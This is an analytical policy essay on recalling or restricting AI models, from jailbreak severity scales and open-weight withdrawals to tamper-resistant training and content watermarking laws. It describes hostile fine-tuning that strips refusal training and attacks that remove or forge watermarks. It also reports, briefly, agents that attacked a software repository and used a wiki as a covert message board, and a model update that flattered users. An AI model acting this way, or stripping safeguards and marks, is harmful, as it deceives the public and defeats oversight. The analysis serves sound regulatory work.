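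The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would set a much higher threshold for blocking a model. The government could block one only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

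If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would have easily failed this legal test. An order based on a much worse jailbreak might also fail, because researchers have no reliable way to turn a model's test results into the probability of an attack, let alone show that one is imminent. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company also has an obvious interest in a strict test after losing its best public model for more than two weeks. A law could instead let officials suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence, then require them to meet a stricter test in court.

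### What narrower orders would need

Officials and developers first need a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a scale with industry partners that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. They can raise the resulting level if the scoring misses something, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0.

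Because the scale measures jailbreaks against existing tools, it may miss growth in the total danger. If every developer's models get better at hacking at the same rate, each new jailbreak may add little to what is already available and score low. Governments may therefore also want an absolute measure of harm. To test the scale, developers, government testers and academics could separately score the same 50 jailbreaks. If they chose the same level for at least 45, an order could reasonably depend on the scale's levels.

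To restrict a model to certain people, a provider needs to check that users are eligible without building a database of their passports. An agency that has already seen someone's identity documents could put a signed credential on their phone. The phone could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that its owner is eligible without giving a name. This would also help with restrictions that aren't based on nationality. Anthropic says it expects to block legitimate attack-testing on Fable until it can better limit access to "known good actors". People could still lend their credentials, and company accounts would need a separate solution. A system would be ready for use in an order if, in a realistic trial, it admitted fewer than one in 100 ineligible testers and approved nearly all eligible users within minutes.

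An order could also name an ability rather than a group of people. Anthropic's classifiers already do something similar by sorting requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. But attackers and defenders often need the same help. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the argument that nobody can remove the ability in Amazon's report without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Researchers would have to show that a provider can switch off one ability within a day, whereas Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on the June fix. They would also have to show that skilled attackers then fail to recover the ability, and that success on ordinary programming tasks falls by no more than one percentage point.

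Any of these orders would disrupt users less if they had a tested older model to fall back on. Greenberg Traurig warns that customers who switch to another model may first have to check it against their own policies, contracts and sector rules. A hospital or bank can't do that in the 90 minutes Anthropic got. Providers could rehearse the switch by moving a small share of consenting customers' traffic to the older model every month and publishing how many more tasks fail. They should also test whether the older model has the ability an order is meant to remove. If the extra failures stayed below, say, 5% for a year and the older model lacked that ability, a regulator could suspend the newer one without stopping most of its users' work.

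## Recalling a model whose weights are public

Anthropic could take Fable 5 away from every customer within hours because customers reached it only over the internet. On 11 September 2026 the European Commission suggested that it might one day order something similar. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents, which had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and used a wiki in Graz as a message board. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted by Cornelißen. For now a fine is more likely. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December.

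Both companies keep their leading models on servers, so either could comply with a recall order. But Article 93, which grants the recall power, makes no exception for open-weight models, and the provider of such a model can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### What an order could reach

The AI Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that firms build on models, and not for models themselves. Under Article 3, the term covers any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission reads Article 93 in the same way, a provider could comply by trying to retrieve copies of a model, even if it retrieved none. The definition also mentions only systems made available to deployers. The Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from that group, so the definition wouldn't cover someone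 running a model at home for fun.

The provider of an open-weight model can delete its download page, ask sites such as Hugging Face to delete theirs, and ask cloud companies to stop running the model. Article 93 gives the Commission power only over providers, and the hosting sites and cloud companies normally aren't the model's providers because they didn't develop it and don't market it under their own names. Most of the large ones would probably cooperate anyway.

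A site can try to block new uploads of a deleted model by comparing each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hash of the recalled file. This catches only exact copies. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does saving the weights in a different number format, which people routinely do to make models smaller.

The cloud companies' cooperation achieves more when the model is large. A four-gigabyte image generator runs on a gaming computer, so its users don't need a cloud company. A language model with hundreds of billions of weights needs several expensive data-centre chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. An order that reached the big hosts would deprive many casual users of such a model, at least until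 hardware became cheaper or somebody compressed the weights. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with its own servers.

Copying makes a recall of open weights "fail", because no order reaches files on private drives or the modified versions that people have made from them. Withdrawal only has to stop further supply. Copying leaves it "weakened", because the big sites can comply while smaller ones keep sharing the file.

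### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two developers withdrew well-known open-weight models in 2024, one within hours of release and the other after almost two years.

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft deleted the models within hours. The next day, the team apologised and said it was unfamiliar with the new release process (post reproduced by Android Authority).

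404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face. They were probably entitled to, since the re-uploaded page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution. The cloud company OctoAI had also put the largest version online as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching its service for the original name could have missed it. The model was still easy to find more than two years later. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024), a commercial host's page for the re-upload, was online in May 2026 with a version compressed to one byte per weight. In July, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though the number of users is smaller because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

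Microsoft deleted the model about as quickly as a developer can withdraw one, but still too late. The case is weaker evidence about harm, because Microsoft withdrew the model over a missing test, not over anything the model had done.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, did serious harm. Runway created it with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse imagery in LAION-5B, a huge index of online pictures that developers used for training. It also identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. David Thiel, the Stanford report's author, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering it for download. But Lloyd Richardson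 of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said "We can't take that back," because many people had the model on their own machines (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

Runway took the model off Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. A researcher had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still public. Other users soon posted copies. One archive, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers a file with the same hash as Runway's original and a lower-precision version that a hash check would miss. Another mirror, described in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026. In November 2024, a Partnership on AI (2024) case study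 said that people were still using the model to generate abuse material.

Neither Microsoft nor Runway acted under a recall order, and neither seems to have pursued the copies. An order requiring the big hosts to search for re-uploads would have done better, since these copies were openly available on the site that had removed the originals.

OpenAI's releases in 2025 show the same contrast within one company. In April it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. By the autumn, that model had more than 3 million downloads a month.

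### Why a patch is no substitute

Many car recalls end with a repair, and software companies fix most faults with an update. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but only users who want it will install it. A hospital probably would, but someone who downloaded the model because of the fault would keep the old file.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful images much harder to create, but they didn't displace the older model among the users a recall most needs to reach. According to O'Brien and Hadero, the older model was still built into other applications and tools, and it remained the favourite for explicit images.

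Users can also undo a patch. Developers often supply filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but someone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, so removing it takes more effort. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training has repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. This can take as little as tens of dollars and a few minutes of computing. One person can do this and share the result, so most users of the altered model pay nothing. There are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

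Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. So a firm that installs a patched model and then fine-tunes it on its own documents may accidentally undo part of the patch.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If nobody can retrieve or repair the copies, the remaining option is to build in protection that survives release. One approach, tamper-resistant training, adjusts a finished model to make it harder to restore a dangerous ability through later fine-tuning. Inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked these methods, the best one resisted only several hundred training steps. Methods that resisted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

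The gap exists partly because developers usually train a model against a narrow range of attacks, and a defence against one kind of modification may not work against another. There may also be a more fundamental limit, because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, and later training may make that knowledge harder to reach without erasing it.

Filtering the pretraining data addresses the problem earlier, by keeping the model from learning harmful material in the first place. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed documents related to biological threats from a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the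 training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

The attack itself was cheap. By the estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, it took

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

or about a millionth of the EU's compute threshold. An attacker who could assemble much more text of that kind could afford to continue. The real obstacle may be finding the text, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

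Even if a filtered model fully resisted fine-tuning, users could still supply the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when its prompt included a document with the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. The host of a closed model can monitor prompts for this, but nobody monitors a private copy. Like a layperson, a filtered model might be worse at finding the right papers and noticing mistakes in them, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

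Results also vary by subject. Filtering has worked best when researchers removed whole areas of science or engineering, and has done little for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking is especially hard to filter because it overlaps heavily with fixing bugs. The method matters too, since one version of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a training run, when fixing it means starting again. Filtering also can't help with models people have already downloaded.

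To test whether filtering dangerous material out of training data has a lasting effect, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and keep the unfiltered one private. Several independent teams would each get a year, perhaps $100,000 and the public scientific literature to teach the filtered model the dangerous skills it lacks. A regulator could reasonably treat the filtering as a partial safeguard if no team closed more than a tenth of the gap between the two models on tests of those skills, and if the models scored within one percentage point of each other on ordinary science. Success on small models wouldn't be enough, since larger ones may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses.

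### Tracing copies and derivatives

A site that wants to remove altered copies can't rely on hashes, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the altered model remains statistically similar to the original. Researchers have built tests that use this similarity to judge whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, either as a faint pattern across the weights or as an unusual response to particular inputs.

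Casper and colleagues calculate that tracing the full family tree of models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. A recall would take less work because the site has to compare each file only with the recalled model, and each comparison takes little compute.

On a site with a million models, even a test that wrongly matched only one unrelated model in a thousand would flag about a thousand by mistake, and their owners would need some way to appeal. Current tests also have trouble with merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of several parents. Distilled models are harder still to identify, because the student's weights are new and its architecture may be different. A newer method looks for signs of shared origin in a model's responses instead of its weights, which might help with distilled models and with services that run a model under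 another name. People who deliberately disguise a model's origin are another problem.

Tracing can at least be tested in a drill. A developer could release a harmless model, and a separate team could upload 200 altered copies to the main hosting sites under misleading names. If the sites found 190 of them within a week and wrongly removed fewer than one in 100,000 unrelated models, the Commission could expect a withdrawal order to clear the places where most people look. The drill would not cover copies that people keep offline or share privately.

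### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. It might first give the model to selected testers, then offer it as a hosted service and watch how people use it. If a serious problem appears during either stage, the developer can still fix or withdraw the model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 eleven days before uploading the weights, which gave it a short time to do this, whether or not it intended the delay as a safety measure.

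Some technical methods also fall between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. A developer can publish most of a model but keep some of its layers on a server, so that nobody can run the model without the server. This slows down a language model, which must exchange data with the server for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers. This is easy when the missing part is small, and researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with size. A developer could in principle encrypt a model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing tools can handle only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. Developers might also release weights that run only on approved hardware.

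All these arrangements protect the public only until the developer publishes the complete weights. A patient attacker can behave well, or stay away, until then. The early stages are more useful for finding accidents and unexpected uses. Researchers could measure how useful by listing the serious problems that come to light in the year after each release of weights and checking how many the hosted stage had already exposed. If it had exposed nine in ten across a dozen major releases, a hosted stage would be worth requiring.

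Developers report doing little of this. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading developers. Six developers reported some safety-related selection of training data. Only gpt-oss came with an evaluation of how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning, and no developer reported tamper-resistant training, staged release or fingerprints. Developers may use methods they don't report, so the true numbers could be higher.

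### The case for open weights

Because published weights can't be recalled and a hosted model can always be opened later, waiting seems safer when in doubt. That doesn't alone establish that governments should stop developers from publishing powerful models. Casper and colleagues put the best open models 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones in 2025. If that gap persists, abilities that developers of hosted models now guard with classifiers and account checks will be available to download within about a year, unless developers of open models hold back.

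Defenders of open weights reply that closed models also have safety drawbacks. Outsiders can examine an open model's internals and test what happens after fine-tuning, which an online interface rarely allows. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with the weights and training data succeeded. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

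Public weights also protect users from the people who control a hosted model. The June order against Fable and Mythos cut off security teams around the world over a dispute in Washington. A team running an open model on its own machines would have kept working. Public weights make unjustified recalls as hard to enforce as justified ones, and a European hospital or an Indian software firm may see an unjustified recall as a more realistic danger than the failure of a justified one.

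Open weights also affect competition. Tse and colleagues argue that they let smaller firms and poorer countries build on frontier models and adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the argument. They still discuss the risks frankly and recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones. A ban in one country might also do little for safety if users there switched to models from foreign developers.

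Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the result was weaker than its own hosted o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. That was a good reason to think this release would change little. But a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, can add up to a large change even if no single comparison would have given a reason to block one. Marginal risk also isn't always small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave offenders something they could not easily get from better-filtered models, and its benefits to everyone else didn't depend on the light filtering.

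It seems sensible to keep most open models legal and easy to publish, but to apply much stricter rules to the few that could help someone cause mass casualties.

### Duties before release

A regulator can't correct a mistake by recalling a model whose weights are public, so it has to be right before they are released. Suppose a serious flaw takes three months to discover. The developer of a hosted model can then shut it down, which limits the public's exposure to three months. If people keep using an open model for three years, the exposure lasts 12 times as long. A regulator that would tolerate a 1.2% chance of such a flaw in a hosted model should therefore accept only a 0.1% chance in an open one to keep the expected harm the same. Even 0.1% is generous, because it assumes that the open model does no more harm per month than the hosted one, although its users can remove the safeguards.

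Tse and colleagues draw the same practical conclusion and want lower triggers for concern when a developer plans to publish weights. But no test can yet distinguish a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic flaw from a 1% chance, let alone allow for later advances in elicitation. Duties before release can therefore do only part of what a recall does. Such duties would have exposed Stable Diffusion's weak filtering, for example, because testers could have seen what the model produced.

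The most useful duty would be for developers to test a model before release in the form an attacker could use, with the filters off and after determined fine-tuning. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. Researchers would need to agree on a minimum budget, as with audits, and on a standard set of modifications. They could check the standard by following released models for two years. The test would be strict enough for a law if the most dangerous ability anyone drew out of a model rarely exceeded what its developer had found before release.

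The EU's duty to assess systemic risks normally doesn't cover a model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is open to argument, because Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could claim this exclusion until it uploads the weights, when it is too late to stop the copying.

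A compulsory hosted stage would largely solve that problem. Once a company offers a model to customers in the EU, the model is on the market, and the Commission can evaluate it under Article 92 and restrict it under Article 93 while every copy is still on the company's servers. Judging by METR's experience with Mythos 5.1, eleven days would be too short for a serious evaluation. Two or three months would be more realistic, and the delay would burden open developers less than a ban. A hosted stage would not stop a leak or a deliberate early upload. It also would not have helped Microsoft, whose researchers accidentally broke an existing rule against publishing untested models. A company can guard against such mistakes by locking its publishing account until a second person confirms that the tests are complete.

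## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

A government that can't recall a model may still be able to make the model's output recognisable. The EU, California and China now all require companies to mark AI-generated content with a label that people can see, a hidden signal that software can read, or both. The two main kinds of hidden signal are provenance metadata and watermarks. Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made, attached to that file. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself that a detector can find.

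### What the three laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark on the output and give people a way to detect it. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video that people would wrongly take for authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

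These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed one of them for existing systems. The EU published that law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer systems had to comply at once, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The grace period, which has now expired, didn't cover visible labels on deepfakes or the separate duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

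The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out the details and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. It acknowledges that no single technique is good enough for most content, so signatories put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Signatories must also offer a free detector, but they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts because its results can mislead.

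According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI and DeepSeek were not on the list. The law still applies to any generator they offer in the EU, and they have to prove compliance in another way.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to include a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and run a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Some of those tools were missing at the start, Gonzalez reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (2026). The Act at first applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed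 that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September, so the Act now also covers small companies' public image generators, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

China's labelling measures and a compulsory technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must visibly label content that could mislead people, such as chatbot text and synthetic voices, and add hidden metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content when they post it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's duties and keep a record for at least six months.

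The EU places no such duties on platforms or private users. Under the Article 50 guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, a platform that only spreads other people's content is not a deployer, and neither is a private individual who posts a deepfake on social media for non-professional reasons. California's approach to platforms is closer to China's. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires large platforms to check what users post for standard provenance data.

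### A signed image on its way to a platform

Most signed metadata follows C2PA, a standard maintained by a coalition of technology and media companies. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU code's requirements.

Suppose someone asks a hosted generator for a picture of a flooded street. The generator's software writes a short record stating that an AI system made the image, which system, and when. It computes a hash of the image, then signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to confirm who signed the record and that the image hasn't changed since. A camera that supports C2PA does much the same for each photograph, except that its record describes a real exposure.

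The user then brightens the sky in an editing program, so the old hash no longer matches. If the program supports the standard, it adds a second record to the file, describing the change and referring to the first record, and signs that too.

Next the user uploads the picture to a social platform. The platform shrinks it and saves it in its own format to save storage and bandwidth, which often discards the attached records. Even if the platform kept the records, their hashes wouldn't match the new file. The platform would have to verify the history before shrinking the image, show viewers a label, and then sign a new record for the smaller version.

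Platforms can do all of this with existing tools, so metadata is only "weakened" by re-encoding. But a mark has to survive handling by every company that receives the file. DLA Piper describes chains of suppliers in which nobody deals with the label because each assumes another is doing it. A screenshot is a new file with no history, and no platform can restore that history from metadata alone.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed a picture, not that the picture is true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that wasn't an authentic photograph.

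### Counting green words

Text watermarks work differently because there is no file to attach anything to. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) by Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland. A language model scores each possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Before each pick, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers rarely notice because there are usually several good ways to continue a sentence.

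Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many tokens in a text are green. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, a person who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens about that often. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Take a text of 200 words, treat each word as one token, and let half the vocabulary be green. Chance would give about 100 green words. If the text has 130,

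z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

A person would reach 130 green words by accident about as often as 200 tosses of a fair coin give 130 or more heads, or roughly 1.3 times in 100,000. If schools ran ten million human-written texts through a detector with this threshold, it would wrongly flag about 130 of them. (The bell-curve approximation behind z gives 110.) The rate is very low, but each of those 130 students could face an accusation they could not disprove without the key.

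If someone rewrites half of the watermarked text, the untouched 100 words still contain about 65 green ones, but the new 100 contain only about 50. The total is about 115, and z falls to about 2.1. Hardly any such text would reach the old threshold. A detector could lower the threshold to 115 green words, but about 2% of human-written texts would reach that by chance. Among ten million such texts, about 200,000 would be falsely flagged as AI-generated.

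Longer texts are much easier to judge because the excess of green words grows in proportion to T, while the chance fluctuation grows only with its square root. With 800 words, half of them rewritten, z is back at 4.2. This agrees well with a later experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which people paraphrased watermarked text. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. The EU code requires a watermark on texts of 200 tokens or more, so many of the texts it covers are long enough to identify when unedited but too short once half the words have been rewritten.

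The arithmetic also holds only if each word is independent evidence. A human text that repeats one phrase 20 times could repeat the same chance run of green words each time, so a well-designed detector counts the phrase once.

The watermark's strength also depends on what the model is asked to write. A short story allows thousands of free word choices, but reciting a statute allows almost none, and the software can't favour green words where only one word is right. Program code has the same problem. The European Commission exempts code from the marking duty, but its reason is that code is meant to be read by computers rather than people.

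Detectors that look for the style of AI writing instead of a planted mark would avoid some of these problems. The EU code treats them as too immature to rely on, which may be too pessimistic for text. In a 2025 comparison at the University of Chicago, Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detector Pangram could recognise AI text reliably while keeping false alarms to 0.5%. But even at that rate, it would wrongly flag up to 50,000 of every ten million human texts, several hundred times as many as the watermark test would at its stricter threshold.

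### Generators that users run themselves

The green-list method adds its watermark in the software that picks each token, not in the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can avoid the watermark by running them with other software. The first public code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to each image in a separate step that users could skip.

EU law does little about this. According to the European Commission, the provider of an open-source AI system must mark its output like any other provider. But a developer who publishes only a model, as a component for others to build on, has no duty under Article 50. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the code, in December 2025, suggested that developers build marks into open weights during training. In the final version, developers are only "encouraged" to apply watermarks at the model level.

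California tried to regulate open models through the sites that distribute them. Starting in 2027, AB 853, the 2025 amendment to its Act, bars these sites from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures. A large site could enforce this at the point of download, but whoever downloads a compliant generator can then change the software so that it no longer adds them.

A watermark would last longer if it were part of the weights, so that the model favoured green words whatever software ran it. This would mark the model's output, unlike the fingerprints that help hosting sites recognise a copied model. Researchers at Stanford showed in 2023 that a language model can learn to do this by imitating watermarked text, but that ordinary fine-tuning could remove the watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested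 the existing methods against common changes to open models, such as fine-tuning, compression and merging, and found that none of the methods was durable.

Meta researchers built a similar watermark for images, called Stable Signature, into the part of the model that produces the final picture. It survived heavy cropping, but later work removed it by modifying the model. A compulsory watermark therefore fails for open-weight models, because users can copy the model and modify it. Those who object to the watermark can remove it without losing much, so keeping it depends on users' cooperation.

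### Can any watermark survive a determined attacker?

Even a hosted model's watermark may have a limit that better engineering can't remove. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues at Harvard and other universities define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They prove that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

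- The attacker can judge whether a piece of content is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small changes that keep the quality intact reasonably often, and enough of these changes in a row can lead to almost any other good response.

The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. This is because a useful watermark can cover only a tiny share of the good responses to a request, since otherwise it would flag a lot of human work. If an attacker can move freely among good responses, nearly all the ones they might end up with are unmarked. The first assumption also becomes easier to satisfy as AI improves, because better models judge quality better.

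The second assumption is easier to dispute. It seems plausible for a 300-word product review, which has an enormous number of slight variations that are just as good. It is less obvious for a long technical argument, where changing one step may require changing ten others at once, and an attacker who makes only small changes might never reach most of the good versions. Nobody has shown which kinds of content satisfy the assumption.

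Another reply is that the proof shows removal is feasible, but a law may need only to make it inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks, which resist a limited set of changes, are possible and can be useful. Their attack worked with models weaker than the ones that had produced the watermarked content, so an attacker can keep most of the quality of a better model. This partly answers the objection that anyone able to remove a watermark this way could have written the text with an unmarked model in the first place, though the objection holds for some text.

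Attackers have succeeded in most experiments. Kassis and Hengartner (2025) tested one general attack against several leading image watermarks, and afterwards none was detected more than 43% of the time. The winners of a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible damage to the images. For text, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) evaded every watermark they examined, using less than seven hours of computing on a graphics processor.

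An attacker can also forge a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2024 that, for less than $50, they could imitate text watermarks well enough to fool the detector more than 80% of the time. Someone could use this to make a genuine document look AI-generated, and a politician caught on video could use a forged video watermark to claim that the footage was fake.

These were skilled researchers trying to defeat the marks, and everyday handling is much gentler. Stable Signature's inventors reported that they could still identify the source of more than 90% of images after cropping away nine tenths of each picture. A hosted model's watermark is "weakened" because it can survive compression and cropping, but a determined person can probably remove it. A legal rule that treated the absence of a watermark as proof of human origin would "fail".

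### Labels in use

Most public evidence on compliance comes from before the EU and Californian duties began, so it shows how companies behaved when marking was voluntary. In a 2025 paper, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marks and 18% had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes.

Even marked content often reached viewers without a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger test the same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items across several platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Many of these companies had publicly promised to label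 AI content. The tests suggest that the platforms' handling of the marks was at least as much of a problem as the marks themselves.

Political advertising is a harder case because visible disclosure usually depends on the people who made the content. The Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% carried no disclosure. Some used AI only as a substitute for stock footage, and disclosure rules vary from state to state, so the figure doesn't show how many videos broke the law. But most of the videos came from named organisations that had lawyers and something to lose, and anonymous accounts have even less reason to label what they post.

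### Labels for honest makers and labels for dishonest ones

A news agency that signs its photographs wants readers to be able to check them. It will choose cameras and software that keep the metadata, complain when a platform strips it, and publish the original if someone doubts a copy. The attacks described above matter little here, because the agency gains nothing by removing its own mark. Provenance metadata works for this purpose wherever the platform preserves it.

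A label meant to expose a fraudster has to survive attempts to remove it by the person who controls the file, and people have to be able to infer something from its absence. Labels currently meet neither condition. Someone planning a serious deception can use an open-weight model and leave no mark.

Most people who spread AI-generated content use a popular app, like the result and post it without thinking about labels. Automatic marks in hosted generators are most useful for this group because they require no decision from the user. They will also catch some criminals, since many fraudsters put little effort into avoiding detection. These benefits seem to be the best argument for Article 50's marking duty, and they don't depend on watermarks being unbreakable.

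Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people judged news headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. An honest publisher that adds visible labels therefore loses some trust, which puts it at a disadvantage to dishonest competitors that omit them. If readers get used to labels, they may also come to assume that unlabelled content is authentic, which would help people who evade the rules.

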